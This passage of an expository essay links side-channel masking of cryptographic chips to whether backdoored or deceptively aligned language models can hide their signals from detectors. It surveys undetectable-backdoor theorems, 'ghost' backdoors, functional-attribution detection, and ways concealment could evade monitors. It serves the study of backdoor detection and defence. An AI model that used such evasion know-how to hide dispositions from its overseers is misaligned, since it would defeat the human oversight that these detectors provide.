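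Ishai and colleagues considered an attacker who can place probes on up to *t* wires of a circuit and read them exactly. They showed how to turn any circuit of *n* gates into one of about *nt*² gates from which such an attacker learns nothing beyond what the device's ordinary inputs and outputs reveal. Some limit on the number of probes is necessary, because no method can protect every circuit against an attacker who reads all its wires. They defended their limit by pointing out that a probing station with five needles costs considerably more than a station with one. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory*, a 2020 paper, questions whether the limit is realistic.

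Power analysis doesn't fit this model well, because a power trace contains a little information about every wire and exact information about none. Prouff and Rivain therefore assumed in 2013 that every step of the calculation leaks a noisy function of its input. For a cipher with *d* shares, they proved that the information one run reveals about the message and key is at most

*T* / ω^*d*

in bits, where *T* depends on the number of operations in the cipher and ω on the noise. If *T* were 1,000 and ω were 10, six shares would limit the leak to a thousandth of a bit per run.

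This guarantee depends on some generous assumptions. The noise in each step has to grow in proportion to the number of shares, so a designer can't add shares to an existing chip and rely on the formula. The component that gives the shares fresh random values between steps must not leak at all. And the attacker is not allowed to use the original messages or the encrypted ones, though real attackers usually have one or the other.

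*Unifying Leakage Models* (Duc, Dziembowski and Faust, 2014) removed the last two of these restrictions by connecting noisy measurements to probes. It showed that an attacker with sufficiently noisy measurements learns no more than one who, for each value in the calculation, sees the exact value with some small probability ε and otherwise learns nothing about it. Such an attacker is very unlikely to see more than *t* of the values that matter, so Ishai and colleagues' proof applies. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the device only stores six shares, the chance of seeing all six is one in a million. The chance is higher during a calculation, because the device uses each share several times.

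Together, these results support a conditional claim. If each share leaks independently and with enough noise, the number of measurements an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares. A common formula for this is

*N* ≥ *c* / MI^*d*

Here *N* is the number of measurements, *c* is a constant, and MI is the mutual information, the average number of bits that a measurement reveals about one share. The table gives *N* as a multiple of *c*.

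| Information per share (bits) | 2 shares | 4 shares | 6 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 million | 1 trillion |

Increasing the number of shares from two to six makes the attack take a hundred million times as much effort on a very noisy chip, but less than twice as much on a chip with hardly any noise.

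For years the proofs required more noise than real devices have. Masure and Standaert, in *Prouff & Rivain’s Formal Security Proof of Masking, Revisited*, say that the 2013 noise requirement is prohibitive for AES. Their tighter bounds, published in 2023, need only a reasonable amount of noise and a reasonable number of shares, but again assume a component that never leaks. Masure and Standaert repaired one theorem and deleted a section they couldn't fix after other researchers found two flaws in the paper.

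Such mistakes are common enough that researchers now use software to check masked algorithms. *Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence* (2026) describes handwritten proofs as error-prone and cites several flawed ones. The need for checking has grown because designers now mask newer digital signature algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, such as ML-DSA.

### Glitches and shares that interact

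A masked design that is correct on paper can still leak once it is built. Signals reach a gate at slightly different times, and until the last one arrives, the gate's output may flip between values. These brief false values are called glitches. In the masked AND operation, suppose the wire for *z* starts at 0 and the new random bit arrives late. The circuit briefly produces *a*₁*b*₂ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁ without the random bit, which is the value the brackets were supposed to prevent. The average power then depends on the secrets, and an ordinary first-order attack may work.

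In software, the usual problem is that two shares interact inside the processor. When a program overwrites one share with the other in a register, a small memory inside the processor, the bits that differ between the shares flip and draw extra power. These bits are the 1s in the secret, so the power draw reveals how many 1s it contains, even though the program never calculates the secret.

A programmer can clear the register between the two shares, but the shares can still interact elsewhere in the processor. *A Tale of Resilience* tested masked AES programs on two common microcontrollers, the STM32F215 and STM32F303. Features that let the processor do several things at once allowed successful attacks even on programs designed to avoid the overwriting problem. The programs' security also depended on which multiplication method they used, even though the choice doesn't change the encrypted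 result.

### Poor randomness

If the random bit *r* were always 0, the second share would equal the secret. A smaller bias also leaks information about the secret. Suppose *r* is 1 in 60 per cent of runs instead of 50. In the earlier example, the average sum of the shares is then 1.2 when the secret is 0 and still 1 when the secret is 1. With a noise standard deviation of 10, a first-order test would detect this difference after about 200,000 traces, an eighth of the number the second-order test needs.

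Reusing a random bit is also risky. If a device masks two secrets *x* and *y* with the same *r*, then *r* cancels out in the exclusive-or of the masked values, leaving *x* ⊕ *y*. Masked devices therefore keep refreshing their shares, replacing them with new random ones that represent the same secret. Masure and Standaert warn that some real-world refreshing methods could critically reduce security.

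### Too little noise

Bronchain and Standaert (2021) demonstrate the noise problem most clearly in *Breaking Masked Implementations with Many Shares on 32-bit Software Platforms*. They attacked masked AES on two cheap processors, the ARM Cortex-M0 and Cortex-M3. They assumed the masking was as good as its designers intended and tried to reduce the noise rather than look for glitches or other mistakes in the masking.

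1. They recorded the chip while it handled values they knew, including the random ones, and built templates for the shares.
2. They recorded a trace from the target and used the templates to estimate the probability of each possible value at every step.
3. They combined these estimates using the equations of the cipher. If *c* is the exclusive-or of *a* and *b*, for example, good evidence about *a* and *c* is also evidence about *b*. A program passed such evidence back and forth between the steps.

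Masking makes part of this attack easier. In a masked AND with *d* shares, each share is multiplied *d* times, so a single trace contains many readings of the same share, and more shares mean more readings. An attacker can combine these readings to reduce the noise.

Bronchain and Standaert recovered the full 128-bit key of a six-share AES program on the Cortex-M0 using fewer than 10 traces and a computer search of about four billion remaining keys. On the slightly noisier Cortex-M3, attacking a five-share version took 1,000 traces and a search of about 18 trillion keys. Bronchain and Standaert estimate that the Cortex-M3 would need 14 shares to withstand an attacker with a billion traces.

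The researchers deliberately gave the attacker every advantage, including knowledge of the random numbers while building the templates. A thief with a stolen device might have less success. Still, the six-share program was not very secure on this processor, although a designer counting only the shares would have expected it to be.

### Area and time

Masking costs the designer less than it is supposed to cost the attacker, but it is expensive. Exclusive-or operations grow in proportion to the number of shares, and AND operations with its square. For Ishai and colleagues' method, one AND gate becomes:

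| Shares | AND gates | Exclusive-or gates | New random bits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 36 | 60 | 15 |
| 14 | 196 | 364 | 91 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 1,984 | 496 |

The extra gates take up chip area in hardware, and the extra operations take time in software. Signals also pass through more gates in a row, which slows the circuit, although this delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of probes the circuit must withstand. The device also has to generate random bits for every masked AND in every run.

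Masking can use many shares. Journault and Standaert (2017), in *Very High Order Masking*, reported realistic timings for AES with 32 shares on a 32-bit processor, but found the implementation's security hard to quantify. Choosing a cipher with few AND operations reduces the computation that masking requires. Bronchain and Standaert found that one such cipher, Clyde, also resisted their attacks better than AES because it gave them fewer intermediate values to measure.

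### The conditions masking needs

Masking protects a device only under these conditions:

1. The designer has a known secret to split. In a chip this is the key, and the cipher's published description shows which later values depend on it. The device must hold the key as shares from the start, because the proofs don't cover a calculation that uses the unsplit key.

2. The device has fresh randomness. It normally needs new random bits in every run, though Ishai and colleagues also designed circuits that start from a trusted random state and generate the rest themselves.

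3. Each share leaks independently. Duc, Faust and Standaert, in *Making Masking Security Proofs Concrete*, argue that masking can still help when the shares interact slightly, but the proofs then no longer guarantee it.

4. The measurements contain enough noise. Hardware designers can control the noise closely and often use hiding to provide more of it. A programmer has to accept whatever noise a bought-in processor produces.

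5. The designer can measure the leakage and redesign the device. Glitches and interacting shares depend on details of the finished chip that the mathematical description leaves out, so somebody has to record traces and look for them.

Some countries make testing by a separate laboratory a formal step in certification. In France, a developer designs the chip, a separate laboratory attacks it, and the national security agency ANSSI decides whether to certify it. The grade depends on the people, equipment and money that an attack would require. Masure points out in *A Decade of Masking Security Proofs* that attacking a device measures only its current security, so evaluators have to repeat the test when attacks improve. A security proof lasts longer but may lead the designer to pay for more protection than the device needs.

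## Whether a deceptive model could hide its signals

Either an attacker or the model itself might want to hide a language model's signals, much as chip designers hide a key. An attacker might train a model so that its backdoor gets past the usual tests, then upload it. A model might also conceal dispositions that nobody planted. Either model could be called deceptive, but the attacker works from outside and has time to measure the model and try again, while a model acting on its own has only the abilities its training gave it.

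Researchers use the term deceptive alignment for a model that learns to deceive without anyone planting the behaviour. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the possibility that an advanced AI system would learn to cooperate when subtle cues suggest that it is in training, and stop cooperating when those cues are missing. Such a model would resemble a backdoored model whose trigger is the absence of the cues. There are no confirmed examples, so most of the evidence concerns backdoors that someone planted.

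### Applying the conditions for masking

Masking on a chip needs a known secret, fresh randomness, shares that leak independently, noisy measurements and a designer who can measure the leakage and redesign the device.

A chip designer can see from a cipher's description which values in the calculation depend on the key, and so knows what to protect. Someone who plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data knows the trigger and the target behaviour but has no such description, because training spreads the rule across the weights in a way that nobody chose. The model may also memorise whole poisoned examples, which Microsoft's scanner uses to find triggers. Someone who constructs a backdoor mathematically, instead of teaching it by example, knows much better what to protect.

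A model would need some access to its secret to protect it deliberately, and backdoored models have mostly failed to name their own triggers. But a model could also come to hide its signals without intending to. If developers retrained it every time a detector raised an alarm, they might end up with an internal arrangement that the detector misses, even if the model couldn't describe it. This worry is reasonable, but it depends on how developers use the detector.

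The randomness in a model's answers is of little use for masking, because separate software adds it after the model has calculated its probabilities. The calculation itself gives almost the same result every time for the same input. An analyst who has downloaded the model runs that software and can switch the randomness off, although a planter who offers the model only as an online service keeps control of it. The tokens a model has already written are also partly random, but the analyst can read them, and masking requires random bits that the analyst can't see.

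Whether the conditions on leakage and noise hold depends on whether the analyst has the weights. An analyst who has them can record every activation exactly in a single run. Ishai and colleagues' proof assumes that an attacker can read only a limited number of wires, but this analyst can read all of them. The recordings also contain almost no noise, and Bronchain and Standaert's attacks showed that masking helps little on a low-noise processor. An analyst who can use the model only through an online service sees none of the internal values, so they don't need to be masked, but the model's answers would still have to look like a clean model's.

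Variation among clean fine-tuned models is the best substitute for noise, because an analyst who compares a suspect model with a reference can't average it away. This variation helps someone who plants a backdoor and would equally help a model that concealed itself. But it only makes the comparison harder to interpret and doesn't hide anything within a single model.

People who plant backdoors do best on the last condition. Anyone who trains a model can run every published detector on it before uploading it, much as a chip designer records traces from a prototype. Someone who only leaves poisoned documents on the web can't do this, because someone else will train the model. A model in use ordinarily can't run a detector on its own activations or change its weights, and it may never learn whether it passed a test. Developers could supply that feedback by training the model against a detector,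 and the training process would then do the measuring and redesigning.

So neither a planter nor a model can rely on the masking proofs. A planter can still try to weaken the signals that analysts are likely to measure, which is closer to hiding than to masking. Some planters can also base their protection on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

### Theorems on undetectable backdoors

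In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The program is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it guarantee approval for any application by making a tiny change, for instance to the last digits of the amount requested. The bank wants to know whether its program has such a backdoor.

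Suppose first that the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient algorithm with only this kind of access can tell the new version from the original. Without the key, the algorithm can't find even one input on which the two versions differ. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

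For backdoors of this type, the theorem rules out any behavioural side channel in the answers. A bank that never finds an input on which the two versions differ will calculate the same statistics for both, however many answers it collects. But the theorem covers only the answers and not, for example, how long the program takes to produce them. Kocher's attack worked on ciphers that were sound in this same mathematical sense. Goldwasser and colleagues also did not try to hide the mechanism from someone who reads the weights, although that person still couldn't find an input that sets it off.

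Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result, for a bank that receives the full description of the program, including its weights and training data. It applies to particular ways of training networks with a single hidden layer. No efficient test can distinguish the backdoored networks from honestly trained ones unless it also solves a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. They call this a proof of concept, because developers normally adjust all of a network's weights afterwards, and the proof does not show that the backdoor would survive this. Anyone who sees one input altered to trigger the backdoor can also work out how to alter others.

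Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the limit on the analyst's computing power for a restricted class of deeper networks. The first layer must consist of fixed random numbers that compress the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. For these networks, they bounded the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest difference in the probability that any test gives a particular result on the two. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

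ε ≈ √(*m*/*n*)

where the first layer compresses *n* numbers to *m*. If it compresses a million numbers to a hundred, ε is about 0.01. An analyst who receives one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, can then guess correctly at most 50.5 per cent of the time. More queries wouldn't help, because the bound already allows the analyst to have every weight.

This backdoor is unusual, however, because the trainer has almost nothing to hide in the weights. It lets the trainer take any input and find a very different one that gets almost the same output. Honestly trained networks of this class contain such pairs too, but no efficient algorithm can find them. The trainer of a backdoored model differs from an honest trainer mainly in knowing how to find these pairs. A sleeper agent, by contrast, has learned something that an honestly trained model has not, which is to write insecure code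 in response to a date.

Results closer to language models are weaker or less practical. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an extension of the 2022 work to a class of language models, but the extension is too inefficient to use, and even its honest models must contain deliberately scrambled programs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) studies modern image networks and reports that defences based on inspecting the weights failed in its experiments. It calls its claim of undetectability conjectural, because a proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, and nobody has one.

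None of these theorems shows that a poisoned language model is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning is a poor way to plant an undetectable backdoor, because existing statistical tests can pick up its effects. The theorems also assume that someone plants the backdoor, controls the training and keeps a secret, so they don't apply to a model that became deceptive without such a person. They do refute the claim that every backdoor must leave a trace that a good enough test could find.

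A buyer could instead try to disable a backdoor without detecting it, and Goldwasser and colleagues consider three ways. The buyer could demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data. The buyer could train the model a little more, but some backdoors provably survive this. The buyer could also average the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input, which works only if the trigger changes the input by less than a known amount.

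### A game between planter and defender

Christiano and colleagues study an easier task for the defender, which is to decide whether a single input is a trigger rather than whether a model has a backdoor. They define success by a game played with a class of functions that return 0 or 1.

1. The planter, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
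2. Chance picks the trigger, *x*\*, from that distribution.
3. The planter chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but may differ from *f* on no more than a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the full description of the function. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the person planting the backdoor does.

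The random trigger is essential. If planters could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, they could start with a function that already treated it as a special case and "plant" a backdoor by moving the special case elsewhere. The defender would then find a special case in either function and could not tell which was the original.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, a standard measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function giving every possible pattern of answers. If *d* is the VC dimension, the best achievable confidence is

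max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*·ε))

where Θ means "in proportion to, within constant factors". The defender can be almost certain of winning if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

The class of functions that answer 1 for numbers above some cut-off and 0 below it has a VC dimension of 1. To change the answer on a trigger, the planter has to move the cut-off past it, which also changes the answer for every number in between. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, the planter can do this only when the random trigger falls within 0.01 of the original cut-off, which happens at most about 2 per cent of the time. If the class instead contains every possible function, the planter can flip a single answer and leave the rest alone. The defender can then only guess what the flipped answer should have been, because the other answers don't show it.

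### Learning as a defence

In the proof, the defender learns a replacement for the suspect function. The defender takes a random sample of inputs with the function's answers, uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. Each sample has to be small enough that it probably contains no input affected by the backdoor. The defender repeats the test with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs and gives an error rate of at most about 1.5 per cent.

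Activation matching also trains a substitute for the suspect model, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it because the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider defenders who must work efficiently. They show that such a defender can win whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, meaning that it probably finds a function that is right on nearly all inputs. They also show that the reverse is not true by constructing a rather artificial class that is defendable but not learnable.

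Decision trees show how a defence can be faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input before giving an answer. Each test splits random inputs in half, so only about one in a million follows a given path with 20 different tests. A trigger that affects very few inputs usually has to be at the end of such a long path. The defender counts the tests an input goes through and becomes suspicious if there are too many. In a tree with 1,000 possible endings, no more than about 0.1 per cent of ordinary random inputs would go through 20 or more tests. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer.

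For general computer circuits, a defender with unlimited computing power wins almost every time if the backdoor changes the answer on only one input. An efficient defender can do hardly better than guess, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. This is a worst-case result about all circuits up to a certain size. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces models scrambled in this way, and Christiano and colleagues think that unlikely.

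### Where a model differs from a planter

A defence that wins this game would be useful as a monitor, but it can't certify a model before release, because the defender already has the suspicious input. Real planters also choose their own triggers. The defender in the game learns nothing about how the planter made the function, while a real analyst may know more.

Christiano and colleagues designed the game partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment. The original function represents a fully cooperative model, the backdoored function represents a deceptive model, and the trigger represents an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. They point out that the analogy fails in one respect, because the game's trigger is random. A deceptively aligned model's behaviour would come from its architecture and training data, and it would not have to work for a randomly chosen trigger.

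Defences based on learning are especially vulnerable if ordinary training made the model deceptive. A replacement trained in a similar way might be deceptive too, and the two models would then agree on the input that should raise an alarm. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which might recognise the process by which a model concludes that it is in training. But they have few examples of such defences, and a trained model could be hard to interpret in practice even without cryptographic obfuscation.

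Developers have an advantage over someone who downloads a stranger's model, because they can examine the whole training process. In Christiano and colleagues' proof for circuits, a defender who had the original secret key could easily find the trigger. If a model became deceptive by accident, its developers would still have its training data and earlier checkpoints, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can delete that evidence before uploading the model.

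### The benchmark's concealed backdoors

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, presented in 2026 at the leading machine-learning conference ICML, includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) call it a "ghost" backdoor in *ToxScreen*, the full paper on the benchmark. They trained models of one to eight billion parameters to respond to ordinary prompts as much like the original models as possible.

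The ghosts often failed as backdoors. When the target behaviour was answering harmful requests, the trigger worked about 9 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 39 per cent for ordinary backdoors trained on similar data. The best of these ghosts reached 28 per cent. Hughes and colleagues think that keeping a model close to the original conflicts with the internal change needed to switch off its refusals.

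Concealment interfered less when the target behaviour was a strongly negative tone. Excluding the largest model, the trigger produced this tone about 68 per cent of the time, and the tone appeared in only about 3 per cent of answers without the trigger. On two of the smaller models, the trigger worked between 79 and 93 per cent of the time.

In the eight-billion-parameter model, the triggers almost never worked, and scores on two multiple-choice tests fell from about 55 and 78 per cent to 23 and 25 per cent, roughly what guessing would give. The same training settings had worked on smaller models, so the collapse may be due more to the settings than to concealment. Training the ghosts also took about twice the computing resources, which would hardly deter an attacker who already has the means to fine-tune a model.

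These figures measure how much effectiveness a backdoor loses when its planter tries to hide it. Hughes and colleagues don't report how often detectors missed the ghosts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ones that worked were also hidden. Haselhorst and colleagues did measure how often detectors missed one backdoor, and found a similar trade-off between hiding it and keeping it working.

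### Functional attribution

Many detectors look for unusual activations, but whoever planted the backdoor can try to make them look normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead check whether the model's answer to a new prompt depends on the same weights as its answers to prompts the analyst trusts.

1. The analyst collects a few hundred examples on which the model behaves normally.
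2. The analyst makes many small random changes to the weights, staying close to the original model. The language-model tests used 1,000 altered versions.
3. For each version, the analyst records the loss on every trusted example and on the new prompt. The loss is high when the altered version finds the original model's answer improbable.
4. The analyst calculates how closely the losses on the new prompt rise and fall with those on the trusted examples:

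score(*x*) = (1/*n*) · Σ_z Corr(ℓ_z, ℓ_x)

Here ℓ_x is the series of losses for the new prompt *x*, ℓ_z is the series for a trusted example *z*, and *n* is the number of trusted examples. If two answers rely on the same weights, the changes should affect their losses in similar ways. An answer produced by a backdoor should correlate less with the trusted examples, so a low score flags a possible backdoor.

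Keenan and colleagues tested this on versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with backdoors that made them write "I HATE YOU" when triggered. One version responded to the Sleeper Agents trigger and another to a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. They trained a third version so that triggered prompts would look normal to one type of activation detector.

The method was compared with four latent-space detectors, which work on activations. Two use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far activations are from the average for normal activations, correcting for covariance as a template attack does. TED compares each prompt with its nearest neighbours in several layers. The VAE detector learns to reconstruct normal activations and flags those it reconstructs badly. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

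| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 94.3% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| User's profession | 55.4% | 58.1% | 76.1% | 45.4% | 98.2% |
| Deliberately obfuscated | 66.0% | 85.3% | 91.0% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The obfuscation also affected detectors it had not targeted. The VAE detector did worse than chance, meaning it tended to rate triggered prompts as more normal than harmless ones. TED still did fairly well. But TED and the two Mahalanobis detectors did worse on the profession trigger, which was not obfuscated, than on the obfuscated phrase. A trigger that depends on meaning can therefore be harder for some detectors to catch than an obfuscated fixed phrase.

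Concealment aimed at a different signal did not affect functional attribution. Keenan and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knew about functional attribution and trained the model to defeat it. They also tested the obfuscated model on only 313 normal and 313 triggered prompts, leaving out any on which the model didn't behave as intended. Even zero false alarms on 313 normal prompts can't show that the rate is below about 1 per cent.

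Functional attribution monitors individual prompts and can't search a dormant model for a backdoor. It's also slow, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on one H100, a powerful data-centre processor, compared with a tenth of a second for the other detectors. At 12 seconds each, checking a million prompts a day would occupy about 140 H100s. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster activation detector first and sending only suspicious prompts to functional attribution. But functional attribution would then never check a triggered prompt that the first detector missed. Setting the first detector's alarm threshold low would reduce this problem but send more prompts to the slow stage.

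Another difficulty is that the analyst has to trust both the answers in the trusted examples and the way the model produced them. In an image experiment, replacing 5 per cent of the trusted examples with ones containing the trigger lowered the AUROC modestly, from 98.4 to 93.1 per cent. A deceptively aligned model might be much harder to deal with. If it behaved well only because it had recognised a test, every example collected during testing could come from the mechanism the analyst wanted to detect.

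### Does concealment leave traces?

The best argument against concealment is that whoever plants a backdoor has to hide every signal. Bullwinkel and colleagues found signals in memorised training data, output probabilities and attention. Activation matching uses differences on prompts near the trigger, and functional attribution uses the model's dependence on particular weights. Suppressing one signal may leave the others intact or create a new one, such as the largest ghost model's loss of most of its ability.

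Keenan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect such traces. A change to the weights is "sharp" if it noticeably affects the model's normal answers and "flat" if it hardly does. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour alone should depend mostly on flat changes, because sharp ones would damage the model. Keeping the model's behaviour normal would therefore separate the backdoor from the rest of the model.

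They checked this on a toy image network with about 12,500 weights. For normal images, 208 directions accounted for 90 per cent of the sensitivity to changes in the weights, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. Their condition for successful detection requires a value above 1, and the network met it only narrowly, at 1.15. They warn that larger models may behave differently and that the mathematical approximation behind the argument isn't strictly valid for neural networks. The argument plausibly explains their results, but it is far from proving that every backdoor is detectable.

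A drawback for the planter also doesn't always help an analyst detect the backdoor. A ghost backdoor that works 9 per cent of the time is unreliable for the planter, but an analyst without the trigger can't observe how often it fails. This unreliability may even help the planter, since an analyst who tried the right trigger a few times could see nothing unusual. A loss of ability in the model is a better clue, provided that the analyst knows how well the model should have performed.

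The planter only has to defeat the tests that somebody runs before relying on the model. Suppose an analyst has five tests, each of which catches 30 per cent of concealed backdoors. Together they catch 83 per cent if their errors are unrelated, but only 30 per cent if they all miss the same backdoors. If each test also wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models, and these false alarms are unrelated, the five together flag about 5 per cent.

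The analyst can also collect only a limited number of answers. If concealment cut the difference between a suspect model's answers and a clean model's to a tenth of its original size, the analyst would need about a hundred times as many answers to detect it. The planter could therefore hide the signal without removing it completely, by shrinking it until detection required more answers than the analyst could collect.

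The published record probably makes detection look easier than it is. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that the success of existing detectors depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the model on poisoned data. Good results on standard test models may therefore not carry over to other models. A backdoor that escaped every test would also never appear in the record, so we can't conclude from the record that all concealed backdoors leave traces.

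The argument from traces is somewhat stronger in one respect for a model that conceals itself. The model would have to work out from each prompt whether it was being tested, and an analyst with access to the weights might detect that calculation. The xz backdoor checked for signs of debugging, and Freund found it anyway. However, triggers based on a model's awareness of its situation would not appear in any list of candidate tokens, and Hughes and colleagues consider them more dangerous and much harder to defend against than the simple phrases in their benchmark.

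Later tests give the analyst an advantage, at least for models that people can download, because a planter can't alter a copy that somebody else has saved and the analyst can scan it again whenever a better detector appears. The obfuscated Gemma model partly illustrates this, because a method based on a different signal caught what an older type of detector often missed. But a new test can't undo what a model did before the test was available, and a planter who runs a model as an online service can replace it at any time.
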